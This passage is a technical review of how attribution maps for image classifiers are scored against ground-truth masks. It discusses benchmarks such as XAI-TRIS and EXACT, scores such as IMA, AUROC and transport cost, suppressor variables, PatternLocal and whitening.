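Researchers who predict where people look have argued about these scores for longer than those who test attribution methods. Bylinskii and colleagues used 300 photographs, each viewed for two seconds by 39 people, and treated the places where the viewers' eyes rested as the correct answer.

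To measure how much misses affect each score, they set a random selection of the correct map's brighter pixels to zero and expressed the loss as a percentage of the gap between the best possible score and chance. With half of these pixels gone, AUROC lost 36% and transport cost lost 3%. With three quarters gone, the losses were 60% and 17%. By the same calculation, the single-pixel map of the strip loses 50% on AUROC, 19% on transport cost and nothing on IMA. Transport cost lost so little in the photographs because the deleted pixels were scattered, so surviving neighbours could supply each one from a short distance.

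This result also applies to attribution maps. A model of eye movements is wrong if it misses a place where people looked, but an attribution map may be right to leave out part of the mask. Low sensitivity to misses is therefore more useful in a score for attribution maps.

The argument for tolerating small position errors is weaker for synthetic images than for eye-tracking data. Eye trackers are imprecise, and the researchers blur the recorded positions partly for that reason, so a prediction slightly to one side may be right. In a synthetic image, the researcher knows exactly which pixels the mask covers, so a near miss needs another explanation, such as a suppressor variable next to the figure or a method that returns coarse maps.

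Bylinskii and colleagues also found that using the same central blob as the map for every photograph scores well. Its AUROC was 0.78, almost as good as the 0.80 from using one person's eye movements to predict everyone else's. Its transport cost was 3.72, against 3.48 for the single person and 6.35 for a uniform map. People tend to look at the centre, and photographers tend to put things there. Synthetic benchmarks can avoid this bias by moving the figure around, but the centre map still had a better transport score than the uniform one on the strip, where every position was equally common. A useful control from this field is to score the correct map of one image against the answer for another, which shows how much of a score comes from where figures usually lie.

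Bylinskii and colleagues ranked the models on the benchmark by each score and found that transport cost gave a similar order to scores that ignore distance. Among five of the scores, including AUROC and transport cost, the rank correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.98, where 1 means the same order. They suggest that this is because both kinds of score reward a preference for the centre, and because models in 2016 usually erred by highlighting the wrong thing altogether rather than the right thing slightly off target. If AUROC and transport cost rank attribution methods alike, it may similarly be because few of the methods produce near misses, so the agreement wouldn't show that transport cost is redundant.

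Some of the disagreement between scores comes from the form of the maps. Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge (2014) found in *How close are we to understanding image-based saliency?* that common scores ranked models inconsistently. After they converted each map into a probability of looking at each place, adjusting its values, blur and preference for the centre, the rankings largely agreed. *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy* (2017) derived a separate map for each score from each probabilistic model. Rankings were much more consistent for these maps than for the originals, though the scores still disagreed somewhat when all were applied to the same type of map.

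This remedy is harder to apply to attribution methods. A prediction of eye movements can naturally be read as a probability distribution, but attribution values often mean something else. SHAP values, for instance, add up to the difference between the model's prediction for an input and its average prediction, and squaring them destroys that property. If readers only want to find the figure, a benchmark could reasonably use separate images to choose one power for each method, then score the transformed maps. If readers want to use the amounts, the benchmark should leave the values unchanged.

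Bylinskii and colleagues' final recommendation does not transfer well either. For a benchmark like theirs, they favour normalised scanpath saliency (NSS) or a closely related correlation, partly because both treat misses and false positives alike. NSS subtracts the map's mean from every pixel, divides by the standard deviation and averages the result over the true pixels. *xaitimesynth* (2026), a Python package for testing attribution methods on time series, includes an adapted version of NSS alongside AUROC, IMA and top-k precision.

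On the strip, NSS is 1.33 for the single-pixel map and 2 for both the faint-background map and a perfect map. The last two match because subtracting the mean removes any constant importance that a method adds to every pixel. The even background that lowers IMA to 0.60 therefore doesn't affect NSS, and NSS penalises the single-pixel map for a miss that may not be an error.

### From a pattern of scores to its likely cause

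Karagoz and colleagues recommend matching the score to the kind of map a method produces, with overlap scores for compact regions and peak or mass scores for diffuse maps. This is useful for describing one method but not for ranking several, because each would be measured with a different score. Their other advice, to report different kinds of scores together, is safer.

It helps to compare each score with the uniform map's score on the same image, especially for transport. In Clark and colleagues' RIGID results, where the figure moves, the baseline maps' transport scores vary much more than their IMA scores.

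| Pattern | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| AUROC and top-k precision near 1, IMA low | The order is right, but faint importance covers the background. Squaring the map will raise IMA sharply. |
| IMA near 1, AUROC and precision middling, transport high | The map covers part of a compact figure, possibly the part the classifier used. |
| IMA near 1, transport below the uniform level | The map covers one of several parts that lie far apart. |
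| IMA near 0, transport above the uniform level | The importance lies just outside the figure, on suppressors or an outline, or the method always favours the centre. |
| IMA near 0, transport below the uniform level | The importance is in the wrong part of the image. |
| AUROC near 0.5, IMA well above chance | A few true pixels have very high values and the rest are in no useful order, or the software used too few thresholds. |
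| All scores near the uniform level | The map contains little information about where the figure is. |

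## Setting up a fair comparison of attribution methods

Before computing any score, researchers choose a classifier to explain, a set of images, the settings of each attribution method and a way of preparing the resulting maps. Any of these choices can change which method scores best.

### The accuracy bar

Benchmarks exclude classifiers whose accuracy is close to chance. In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark and colleagues require 80% accuracy on test images. Gjølbye and colleagues require 90% in their tests of PatternLocal. Like LIME, PatternLocal fits a simple model near one input, but it then uses the training data to correct that model for suppressors.

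A classifier can meet either accuracy threshold partly by luck. Suppose the two classes are equally common, and a classifier recognises the figure in 60% of images and guesses in the rest. Half of its guesses are right, so its accuracy is 80%, and a quarter of its correct answers are lucky guesses. At 90% accuracy, one in nine correct answers would be a lucky guess.

Clark and colleagues adjusted α, the strength of the figure relative to the background, until the models reached the required accuracy. They trained ten models at each of 20 values of α and chose a value where the average accuracy was high enough. As a result, α can differ between backgrounds. From white noise to correlated noise, it falls from 0.575 to 0.375 in RIGID and from 0.64 to 0.04 in MULT. Comparing the backgrounds is meant to show the effect of suppressors, but in these two scenarios the figure is also weaker on correlated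 noise, so either could cause a drop in the scores. XOR gives the cleanest comparison because α is 0.1 on both backgrounds.

Clark and colleagues warn that their procedure made the RIGID figures unusually easy to see, and suggest fixing α instead. Gjølbye and colleagues report scores over a range of α. In one experiment they also held α at 0.2 and gradually changed the background from white to correlated noise, which makes it much easier to attribute a change in the scores to suppressors.

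A fair comparison needs several trained networks, because training starts from random weights and two equally accurate networks can rely on different pixels. Clark and colleagues score five networks of each type. Scores can also depend on the type of network. On RIGID, a convolutional network and a multilayer perceptron (a plain network without image filters) both meet the accuracy threshold, but the same attribution method can score very differently on the two.

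### Images that every classifier gets right

Clark and colleagues compute maps only for test images that every suitable classifier labels correctly. This tests all the methods and networks on the same images and removes most of the correct answers that were lucky guesses. Five networks guessing independently on an image would all be right only once in 32 times.

The filter also removes every misclassified image, although people often consult an attribution map because a model got something wrong. The images that remain are probably easier than average, with figures that stand out from the noise. The weakest network also limits which images remain for the others. The perceptrons for RIGID on white noise have an average accuracy of 88.9%, so each misclassifies about 222 of the 2,000 test images on average. If the filter requires all five to be correct, it removes at least 222 images, and as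 many as 1,110 if no two networks misclassify the same image. It also excludes these images from the evaluation of the convolutional networks, which classified nearly all of them correctly.

A benchmark should therefore report how many images it removed. It could also score the misclassified images separately, but a low score on them would be hard to interpret because the classifier may not have used the figure at all.

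### Preparing the maps

The first decision about the maps is whether to keep the sign of each value. The IMA formula in *XAI-TRIS* contains no absolute values because Clark and colleagues take them beforehand. Applying it to signed maps can give impossible results. For example, a map with 3 inside the mask and −1 outside would have an IMA of 3/(3 − 1), or 1.5.

Researchers can then score each map separately or average the maps of many images first. On the strip of ten pixels, suppose every map has 0.3 on each of the two true pixels and 0.4 on one background pixel, which varies between maps. A single map has an AUROC of 0.875 and a top-2 precision of 0.5. Averaging eight such maps, one for each background pixel, leaves 0.05 on each background pixel, and both scores rise to 1. IMA stays at 0.60, because averaging maps with equal totals can't move importance into the mask, and the mean transport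 score rises only from 0.84 to 0.86.

Clark and colleagues score single maps and show averages only as illustrations. Scoring single maps is the right test for a doctor looking at one patient's scan. Averages would suit a scientist who wants to know which brain regions matter across patients, but averaging requires figures that stay in one place, so it can't be used for RIGID, where their position varies.

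If we blur a perfect map of the strip by replacing each value with the mean of itself and its two neighbours, AUROC stays at 1 and the transport score falls only to 0.96, but IMA drops to 0.67.

Some methods assign one importance value to each superpixel, a patch of neighbouring pixels. The patches limit the score. If the best-fitting patch has 64 pixels and only 16 belong to the figure, no map made from these patches can have an IMA above 0.25. But patches that follow visible edges can also reveal where the figure is before the method has run the classifier. Scoring random values on the same patches would show how much the patches contribute on their own.

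Thresholds can reverse a result. Gjølbye and colleagues tested nine methods, including two edge filters, on brain scans with three to five artificial lesions each. They scored the full maps, then scored them again using only values above 0.9, out of a maximum of 1. The table shows four of the methods. Costs are fractions of the largest distance in the image, and mass error is the share of importance outside the lesions. Lower is better throughout.

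| Method | Transport cost, full map | Transport cost, above 0.9 | Mass error, full map | Mass error, above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.102 | 0.969 | 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.196 | 0.971 | 0.976 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 0.166 | 0.894 | 0.538 |
| Laplace edge filter | 0.131 | 0.185 | 0.956 | 1.000 |

Applying the threshold moves PatternLocal from second-worst to best on transport cost and Integrated Gradients from first to third. Integrated Gradients has the lowest mass error both with and without the threshold.

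Gjølbye and colleagues consider the thresholded comparison more realistic, since people often look only at the most important superpixels. But the same cut-off keeps very different amounts of each method's map. PatternLocal kept 2.5 superpixels per scan on average, while a method that works pixel by pixel may keep only a few pixels. Even if those pixels lie on one lesion, most of their importance has to be moved to the other lesions, which raises the transport cost. Keeping the same number of pixels for every method would be fairer.

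### How the form of the mask changes the winner

Karagoz and colleagues compared four forms of the mask (region, boundary, box and point) on flat shapes, solid shapes, brain scans and chest scans. For each attribution method, they ranked the forms once using graded maps and once using only the top 10% of values.

They compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. The average τ was 0.67 for flat shapes, 0.42 for both solid shapes and brain scans, and −0.17 for chest scans, where thresholding reversed slightly more pairs than it preserved.

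These figures compare forms of the mask, not attribution methods. But the published scores can also be used to rank the methods, because for each form of the mask they are standardised across the four methods. Two of these need an introduction. Grad-CAM produces a coarse map from a network's last convolutional layer and enlarges it to the size of the image. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies that map by the finer one from Guided Backpropagation. With the filled region as the mask, the winners on the average of four scores are:

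| Data | Graded maps | Top 10% of values |
|---|---|---|
| Flat shapes | Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients |
| Solid shapes | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM |
| Brain scans | Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM |
| Chest scans | Plain gradient | Plain gradient |

The form of the mask can also change which method scores best. For graded maps of flat shapes, Guided Grad-CAM overtakes Integrated Gradients when the mask marks only the boundary of the region instead of filling it.

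Because of the standardisation, the form that a method "matches best" in the paper's rankings is the one on which it did best relative to the other three methods, so adding a fifth method could change which form that is.

Karagoz and colleagues also tried ten thresholds, from the top 1% of values to the whole map. The Hausdorff distance was the score most sensitive to the threshold. It is the largest distance from any point in one shape to the nearest point in the other, so a single stray pixel can determine it. They did not test transport cost, which needs no threshold.

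### Maps made without the classifier

To interpret a score, we need to know what a map could achieve without access to the classifier. Clark and colleagues use four baseline maps for this. The first consists of random values drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and gives the chance level for each mask. The second is the image itself, which shows how well brightness alone reveals the figure. The other two are the outputs of edge filters. The Sobel filter measures how quickly brightness changes across and down the image, and the Laplace filter measures how much each pixel differs from its surroundings.

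Edge filters are hard to beat on correlated backgrounds. Adjacent pixels typically differ by 1.4 standard deviations in white noise, but by only 0.07 in the smoothed noise of *XAI-TRIS*. An edge filter therefore barely responds to the smooth background and responds strongly to the figure's edges. Since the mask includes the figure's blurred border, most of that response counts as correct.

The second baseline needs a more exact definition. Clark and colleagues call the image "rectified", which can mean taking absolute values or setting negative values to zero. In XOR, where half of the shapes are darker than the background, setting negative values to zero would erase the dark shapes from the baseline.

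PatternLocal needs another baseline because it uses the training images as well as the classifier. In LIN, the covariance between each pixel and the label would pick out both shapes without a classifier. Gjølbye and colleagues chose not to use the labels in PatternLocal because the result would explain the task rather than the model. For the same reason, a version that used the labels would make a good baseline.

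### Tuning against the mask

Most attribution methods have settings, and a poor setting can make a good method look bad. Clark and colleagues generally used the defaults. LIME did badly on their 64-by-64 images but better on their 8-by-8 ones, and they suspect the image size was the problem.

Gjølbye and colleagues searched for good settings instead. For each combination of task, α value and trained model, they ran 200 trials on validation images and kept the settings with the lowest average transport cost to the mask. A default that didn't suit the image size therefore isn't enough to explain why LIME lost.

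However, the search did not help all methods equally. PatternLocal had four settings to tune, and LIME had one, the width of the neighbourhood around the input. Integrated Gradients had two, but they mainly control the accuracy of its sum over small steps, so they can't change the map much once there are enough steps. The plain gradient, DeepLIFT, Guided Backpropagation and both edge filters had none. A fairer search could give every method, including the filters, the same extra options, such as a blur of adjustable width.

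The more basic problem is that real users have no mask to tune against, since anyone who already knew which pixels mattered would not need an attribution map. Tuning on separate validation images doesn't solve this, especially in LIN and XOR, where the mask is the same for every image. A benchmark should report both the tuned score, which shows what a method can do with ideal settings, and the default score, which is closer to what most users will get.

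Researchers could also tune a method on one task and score it on another, for example by choosing LIME's neighbourhood on XOR and testing it on RIGID. This would show whether good settings carry over to new problems, as users need them to.

### Differences between images and between models

Scores vary between images and between trained models. Gjølbye and colleagues plot the standard deviation over test images, explaining that the standard error was too small to see. But a standard error over images doesn't measure how much the result would change if someone retrained the network.

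Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 0.10 between images and 0.03 between retrained models, and a benchmark uses five models and 1,000 images. Treating the 5,000 scores as independent gives a standard error of 0.0015. The actual standard error is about 0.014, roughly nine times as large, because there are only five models.

Comparisons between methods should also be paired by image, since some images are harder for every method. If one method scores 0.02 higher than another on every image, but both methods' scores range from about 0.5 to 0.9, their boxplots will look almost identical. *XAI-TRIS* presents its results as boxplots, which don't show the differences between methods on each image.

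Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*. The test takes the difference between two methods' scores on each image, ranks the differences by size and checks whether the positive and negative ones balance. They first compare each method with a random map, using the same map for every method on a given image. Then they compare the promising methods with each other.

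With enough images, even a trivial difference passes such a test, so Gevaert and colleagues also report the share of images on which one method scores better than the other. They compared DeepLIFT with DeepSHAP, a slower method that averages DeepLIFT's results over several reference images. On most of their scores, DeepSHAP did better on 60% to 80% of ImageNet images but worse on most images of handwritten digits. Most of these scores are faithfulness tests, but the same procedure works for scores based on a mask.

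The test can also compare average scores across retrained models, but five models are too few to reach significance at the 0.05 level. Even if one method scores higher on all five, the two-sided p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06. With six models, it can be as low as 0.03.

### One name for opposite scores

Readers also have to check whether a higher or lower score is better, because papers use the same name for opposite quantities and call a single quantity by different names.

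| Source | Name | What it measures | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues, *XAI-TRIS* | EMD | Transport score | Higher |
| Clark and colleagues, on whitening | EMD | Transport score | Higher |
| Gjølbye and colleagues | EMD | Transport cost / largest distance | Lower |
| Gjølbye and colleagues | Importance mass error | 1 − IMA | Lower |
| Geiger and colleagues | False positive attribution rate | 1 − IMA | Lower |
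| Karagoz and colleagues | Background energy ratio, graded maps | 1 − IMA | Lower |

PatternLocal's thresholded result on the brain scans has a cost of 0.102 and a mass error of 0.827, and therefore a transport score of 0.898 and an IMA of 0.173. How large an improvement looks also depends on whether the measure counts down to 0 or up to 1. Reducing the cost from 0.04 to 0.02 halves it, but raises the transport score by only about 2%.

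Rescaling can cause similar confusion. *xaitimesynth* can rescale its areas under the ROC and precision-recall curves to remove the effect of the mask's size, so anyone who reports these scores should say whether they rescaled them.

### A shared platform

Clark and colleagues designed *EXACT* to standardize many of these choices. A researcher downloads training images, a trained network and a code template, then writes a function that takes a network and images and returns attribution maps. The platform runs the function in an isolated container on private test images. It then computes top-k precision, the transport score and IMA, and adds the results to a leaderboard that already includes results for popular methods.

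The 2024 paper describes a prototype that its developers had tested only on the *XAI-TRIS* data. They planned to add the two-blob images with a distractor and the brain scans with artificial lesions, and to have Germany's national metrology institute host the platform on public servers.

Supplying the network makes submissions comparable, but a ranking based on one network doesn't measure how much results vary between networks. Contestants could also cheat even when the test images are private. In LIN, MULT and XOR, the figures are always in the same places, so a function could get a perfect score by returning the fixed mask without using the network. For RIGID, a contestant could use the public *XAI-TRIS* code to generate images with masks and train a second network to find the figures. The platform could detect both kinds of cheating by also running each submission on a network with random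 weights and checking whether the maps change.

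## What the benchmarks have found

Most of the evidence on how attribution methods score comes from five studies co-authored by Stefan Haufe and published between 2022 and 2026. In the earliest, some methods scored nearly perfectly and others barely beat chance. That clear ranking disappeared when the researchers moved on to nonlinear classifiers.

### A clear ranking on linear data

Wilming and colleagues (2022) generated 100 datasets, each with 1,000 of the 8-by-8 images that combine two signal blobs with an overlapping distractor. They trained linear classifiers on 800 images from each dataset and varied the signal's share of the mixture from 0% to 8%. Classification accuracy was at chance level with a 0% share and almost perfect at 8%.

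The attribution methods also started at chance, with an AUROC of 0.5. LIME and two versions of permutation importance levelled off at about 0.6. Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values among the images and measures how much worse the classifier does. SHAP and LRP did moderately well. Pattern, FIRM, PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which use the covariance of the training data, came close to 1 at the strongest signal.

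Permutation importance and LRP scored the upper-right corner, which contains only the distractor, higher than the lower-left corner, which contains only signal. The classifier uses the upper-right pixels to cancel the distractor, so shuffling them ruins the cancellation.

Pattern avoids this error because it calculates each feature's covariance with the classifier's output, which is zero for a suppressor, as in the two-feature example. It does this by multiplying the classifier's weights by the covariance matrix of the features.

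FIRM also divides each result by the feature's standard deviation. PatternNet estimates a pattern for every neuron and passes these patterns back through the network in place of the weights. PatternAttribution uses the product of the pattern and the weights.

The near-perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because the benchmark suits these methods exactly. The best linear classifier has the weights

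w = Σ⁻¹(m1 − m0)

where Σ is the covariance matrix and m1 and m0 are the average images of the two classes. Multiplying w by Σ leaves m1 − m0, so Pattern's ideal map is the difference between the two average images. The mask consists of the pixels where those averages differ. Anyone with the labels could compute the same map without a classifier.

PatternNet and PatternAttribution also scored highly on single images. But Wilming and colleagues noticed that the maps these methods produced barely resembled the images they were supposed to explain and closely matched the average map for the whole dataset. This does not lower a method's score when the signal is always in the same place.

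The correlation between each pixel and the classifier's output reportedly did worse than FIRM and varied more, which is puzzling because the two should rank pixels identically when the classifier is linear and the data are normally distributed. Both divide the same covariance by the pixel's standard deviation, and correlation then divides by the output's standard deviation, which is the same for every pixel. The text describes a correlation with the class label, while the formula uses the classifier's output, so the researchers may have computed a different quantity from the one they defined.

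### The ranking breaks down

*XAI-TRIS* (2024) extended the test to non-linear problems. Clark and colleagues scored 16 methods on 12 datasets, one for each combination of four tasks and three backgrounds. They used a linear classifier, a perceptron and a convolutional network, though the linear classifier can solve only the linear task, LIN. They report the scores only as boxplots, so readers must judge the size of most effects by eye.

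No method was best across all the datasets. PatternNet and PatternAttribution did well in LIN and were the best methods in XOR for the perceptron. The versions of the convolutional network that these two methods required had trouble learning XOR, so Clark and colleagues left those results out. Both methods did worse in RIGID, where the figure moves. Clark and colleagues suggest that these methods reproduce the shapes of both classes whatever the image contains. Such a map matches the mask in LIN and XOR, which contains both shapes at fixed positions, but a fixed map can't match the moving figure in RIGID.

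Three versions of SHAP (Deep SHAP, Gradient SHAP and Shapley value sampling) performed very similarly in most cases, although their designers built them for different purposes. A benchmark that counts them as three methods is therefore less varied than it appears.

### Better classifiers, worse maps

Scores were usually lower and more spread out on smoothed noise than on white noise. The drop was clearest for IMA in the RIGID task. Poor classifiers can't explain the drop, because most were at least as accurate on smoothed noise.

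| Task | Network | α, white → smoothed | Accuracy, white | Accuracy, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIN | Linear | 0.03 → 0.02 | 89.7% | 100.0% |
| LIN | Perceptron | 0.03 → 0.02 | 87.9% | 100.0% |
| LIN | Convolutional | 0.03 → 0.02 | 90.1% | 99.9% |
| MULT | Perceptron | 0.64 → 0.04 | 85.8% | 89.2% |
| MULT | Convolutional | 0.64 → 0.04 | 100.0% | 98.5% |
| RIGID | Perceptron | 0.575 → 0.375 | 88.9% | 99.5% |
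| RIGID | Convolutional | 0.575 → 0.375 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| XOR | Perceptron | 0.1 → 0.1 | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| XOR | Convolutional | 0.1 → 0.1 | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Accuracy fell in only one of the nine rows, even though the figure was fainter on smoothed noise in three of the four tasks. The contrast is more striking in the 8-by-8 version of LIN, where a linear classifier reached 88.9% on white noise with α at 0.18 and 99.9% on smoothed noise with α at 0.0125, about a fourteenth of the white-noise value.

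The classifier could hardly manage this without using background pixels to cancel the noise. These suppressors probably explain both the high accuracy and the low scores, because using the background improves classification but lowers the maps' scores against a mask that excludes it.

An experiment by Gjølbye and colleagues supports this reading. They gradually smoothed the noise at a fixed α. In the XOR task, every method got worse as the share of smoothed noise grew, except their own, PatternLocal, whose scores stayed stable.

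### An edge filter in first place

In RIGID on smoothed noise, the Laplace edge filter had a higher transport score and IMA than every attribution method applied to the perceptron, and came close to doing so for the convolutional network. The filter also beat nearly all the methods in XOR on smoothed noise. It has no access to the classifier, so it did well only because the figure's edges stand out clearly from a smooth background.

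Clark and colleagues say in their abstract that popular methods often fail to significantly outperform random maps and edge filters. But the paper presents boxplots, not significance tests, and most methods beat the baselines on top-k precision for most combinations of network and task. The results strongly support the claim that methods fail to beat an edge filter for RIGID and XOR on smoothed noise, but they don't support it as a general rule.

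The filters' advantage shrinks when the edges are soft. Gjølbye and colleagues used brain scans with blurred artificial lesions. On these scans, almost none of the importance above the 0.9 threshold lay inside a lesion for either filter.

### Equally accurate networks, different maps

On RIGID with smoothed noise, the perceptron reaches 99.5% accuracy and the convolutional network reaches 100.0%. Yet the convolutional network's attribution maps score much higher, especially on IMA, a difference that can't be predicted from accuracy alone.

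The direction of the difference depends on the task. The perceptron did relatively better in MULT and XOR, where the figures stay in place. Clark and colleagues suggest this is because a convolutional network applies the same filters across the image, which suits a moving figure, while a perceptron has separate weights for every position. The two networks' maps also highlighted different parts of the figure and different background pixels.

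A network's earlier training can matter too. Oliveira, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking the influence of pre-training on explanation performance in MR image classification*, added three to five artificial lesions to brain scans from about 1,000 healthy adults. All the lesions in a scan were either round or irregular, and the network had to tell which. The researchers measured roundness by comparing a lesion's area with that of a circle of the same perimeter:

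compactness = 4π × area / perimeter²

A circle has a compactness of 1. Round lesions had to be above 0.8 and irregular ones below 0.4.

They started from two versions of VGG-16, a standard convolutional network, one trained to classify ImageNet photographs and the other to tell men's brain scans from women's. They then retrained each version on the lesions to five different degrees, from only the first block of layers to the whole network. Their only score was top-k precision, calculated on 2,371 test scans that every network had classified correctly.

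The networks pretrained on photographs were more accurate but often produced worse maps. When the researchers retrained only the first one or two blocks, these networks had lower precision under every attribution method. Deconvolution, a relative of Guided Backpropagation, was especially affected, and its maps for these networks showed a regular grid over the whole brain. More retraining generally raised precision, though for some methods precision levelled off or fell slightly near the end.

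Accuracy could confound this comparison, because more accurate networks also tended to have better maps. Oliveira and colleagues repeated the analysis with networks of similar accuracy, and those first trained on brain scans had better maps under every method. This makes it more likely that the earlier training itself improved the maps, but the study covers only one type of network.

Precision also varied widely between scans, from very good to very poor. Oliveira and colleagues take this as a sign that any single map is unreliable. But part of the variation may arise because all the lesions in a scan are of the same type, so a network needs to use only one of them. If a scan has four equally large lesions and a map covers one perfectly but is random elsewhere, its top-k precision is only slightly above 0.25. The researchers observed that maps generally missed some of the lesions. IMA would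 help to distinguish correct maps of one lesion from bad maps, but they didn't report it.

### Where the transport score and IMA differ

In *XAI-TRIS*, the two scores mostly lead to the same conclusions. Under both, the Laplace filter does best in the RIGID scenario with smoothed noise, the versions of SHAP perform almost the same, and no method is best in every case.

By IMA, PatternAttribution was clearly the best method on white noise in LIN, for both the linear classifier and the perceptron, and in XOR, for the perceptron. Clark and colleagues note that this differs from the transport results. The likely reason is that PatternAttribution multiplies patterns by weights, so its values are high only where both are high. This concentrates the map on part of the mask. The transport score penalises that concentration but IMA doesn't, and the penalty is large in LIN and XOR because their masks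 have two distant parts.

Permutation importance also did well on IMA in many tasks with the convolutional network, but poorly with the perceptron. Its maps were among the sparsest in the 2022 experiment, and IMA doesn't penalise sparsity.

### PatternLocal: a covariance pattern for each image

Pattern needs a single set of weights for the whole dataset, which a non-linear classifier doesn't have. PatternLocal, which Gjølbye and colleagues introduced in 2025, calculates a pattern for one image at a time:

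1. Fit a linear model to the classifier's behaviour near the image, as LIME does. This gives the local weights w.
2. Apply the linear model to the training images, which gives each an output ỹ = w · x.
3. Give each training image a weight that is larger the closer it is to the image in question.
4. With these weights, calculate the covariance between each feature and ỹ.

The result is

importance of feature d = Cov(x_d, ỹ) / (Var(ỹ) + λ)

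where λ is a small constant that keeps the result stable when few training images are nearby.

Gjølbye and colleagues illustrate the method with two signals, s1 and s2, and a source of noise, d:

x1 = s1 + d
x2 = s2 − d
x3 = d
label = sign of s1 × s2

The third feature, x3, is a suppressor. A classifier can recover the label by computing (x1 − x3) × (x2 + x3), which equals s1 × s2. Its local weights on x1, x2 and x3 are proportional to s2, s1 and s1 − s2. If s1 is 1 and s2 is −0.5, the weights are −0.5, 1 and 1.5, so the suppressor gets the largest weight.

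The output of the local linear model, however, doesn't contain the noise:

ỹ = −0.5 × (s1 + d) + 1 × (s2 − d) + 1.5 × d = −0.5 × s1 + s2

Since x3 consists only of noise, its covariance with ỹ is zero, so PatternLocal should give it no importance. In a simulation, PatternLocal gave x3 almost none, while LIME, Kernel SHAP and the plain gradient all gave it substantial importance.

The zero is exact only if all training points are weighted equally. The published derivation uses the covariances of the whole dataset, and giving nearby points more weight changes them. If only very close points count, they form a round cloud in which the features are almost uncorrelated, so PatternLocal returns the local weights it started from.

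Suppose d has the same variance as the signals, which is 1, and the weights of the training points follow a bell curve around the input. The suppressor's share of the total importance then depends on the width of that curve:

| Width (standard deviation) | Share of importance on x3 |
|---|---|
| Close to zero | 50% |
| 1 | 33% |
| 3 | 9% |
| Unlimited | 0% |

A wide neighbourhood removes the suppressor but makes the covariances less local, and users have no mask against which to tune the width.

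On the *XAI-TRIS* tasks with a perceptron, PatternLocal did better than all the other methods in XOR and in RIGID on white noise, by both transport cost and importance mass error. In RIGID on smoothed noise, it did much better than the other attribution methods, but only about as well as the Sobel and Laplace filters or worse.

The paper gives numbers only for the brain scans. PatternLocal came second to last on the full maps, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that it "consistently outperforms existing methods" on both benchmarks. With the 0.9 threshold, it came first on transport cost but only sixth on mass error. The table gives means and standard deviations for some of the methods' thresholded maps, and lower is better in both columns.

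| Method | Transport cost | Mass error |
|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.102 ± 0.065 | 0.827 ± 0.057 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.158 ± 0.051 | 0.554 ± 0.422 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.171 ± 0.047 | 0.569 ± 0.422 |
| Plain gradient | 0.171 ± 0.048 | 0.804 ± 0.331 |
| LIME | 0.196 ± 0.062 | 0.976 ± 0.077 |
| Sobel filter | 0.276 ± 0.051 | 1.000 ± 0.003 |

The standard deviations explain much of the disagreement between the columns. For Gradient SHAP, the standard deviation of the mass error is close to the largest possible for that mean (0.50), so in most scans the method's highest values must lie either almost entirely inside the lesions or almost entirely outside. PatternLocal's error is high but varies little between scans. The method marks whole superpixels, and those that overlap a lesion also cover tissue around it. PatternLocal would be more useful to a doctor who wants to know where to look. If the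 exact pixels matter, Gradient SHAP is more accurate on average, but it often misses the lesions almost entirely.

PatternLocal also needs training images that resemble the image being explained and line up with it. Brain scans usually meet this requirement because hospitals take them from standard angles. Gjølbye and colleagues expect the method to have more trouble with ordinary photographs, where the same pixel can show unrelated things from one image to the next.

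### Removing the correlations before training

If correlated pixels create suppressors, removing the correlations first might help. In February 2026, Clark and colleagues tested this with whitening, which replaces the pixels with uncorrelated combinations of them that have equal variance. They applied five transforms to the 8-by-8 *XAI-TRIS* images with smoothed noise, trained new classifiers on the transformed images and scored 16 attribution methods by top-k precision and the transport score.

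| Transform | What it does | Scores, averaged over methods and tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Sphering | Multiplies the image by the inverse square root of the covariance matrix | Nearly as high as on white noise |
| Optimal signal preservation | Does the same with the correlation matrix | Nearly as high as on white noise |
| Symmetric orthogonalisation | Does the same with the average products of pixel values | Nearly as high as on white noise |
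| Cholesky whitening | Goes through the pixels in order and removes what earlier pixels predict | Lower, with some improvement |
| Partial regression | Replaces each pixel with the part that all the others fail to predict | Lower, with some improvement |

Partial regression isn't strictly whitening, since its results can still be correlated. The three successful transforms are closely related, so their success is weaker evidence than three independent successes would be. Because every pixel in this study has an average of zero, the average products of pixel values are the covariances, which makes symmetric orthogonalisation as defined in the table the same as sphering. Its results were also nearly identical to those of optimal signal preservation.

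Clark and colleagues also report that the gain varied substantially across attribution methods and types of network. In their comparison of all 16 methods, symmetric orthogonalisation raised both scores only slightly and left the general pattern of results unchanged. The study shows these results only in figures, so the exact gain for each method is unclear.

Their theoretical analysis suggests the opposite. They derived the best linear classifier for two features, one containing the signal and the other a suppressor, and found that only partial regression reduced the suppressor's weight to zero. With a noise correlation of 0.8 and equal noise variances, the suppressor's weight, as a fraction of the signal feature's, is 0.80 before any transform, 0.69 after Cholesky whitening, 0.37 after sphering and 0 after partial regression.

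Cholesky whitening can also give the suppressor, x2, zero weight if x2 comes first in the order. The transform then removes from x1 everything that x2 predicts, and the classifier needs only the remainder. Clark and colleagues report a non-zero weight for this order too, but their formula appears to swap the features while keeping the class averages in the original order.

They explain partial regression's poor results on images by arguing that its success doesn't extend beyond two features. For a linear problem, however, it does. If Λ is the inverse of the covariance matrix, partial regression replaces feature d with

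(Λx)_d / Λ_dd

and the best linear classifier on the new features gives feature d a weight proportional to

Λ_dd × (m1 − m0)_d

This is zero for every feature whose average is the same in both classes, however many features there are, so the explanation must lie elsewhere. Three of the four tasks aren't linear. Also, neighbouring pixels in smoothed noise can be predicted almost perfectly from each other, so partial regression leaves tiny residuals that are hard to calculate accurately and to learn from.

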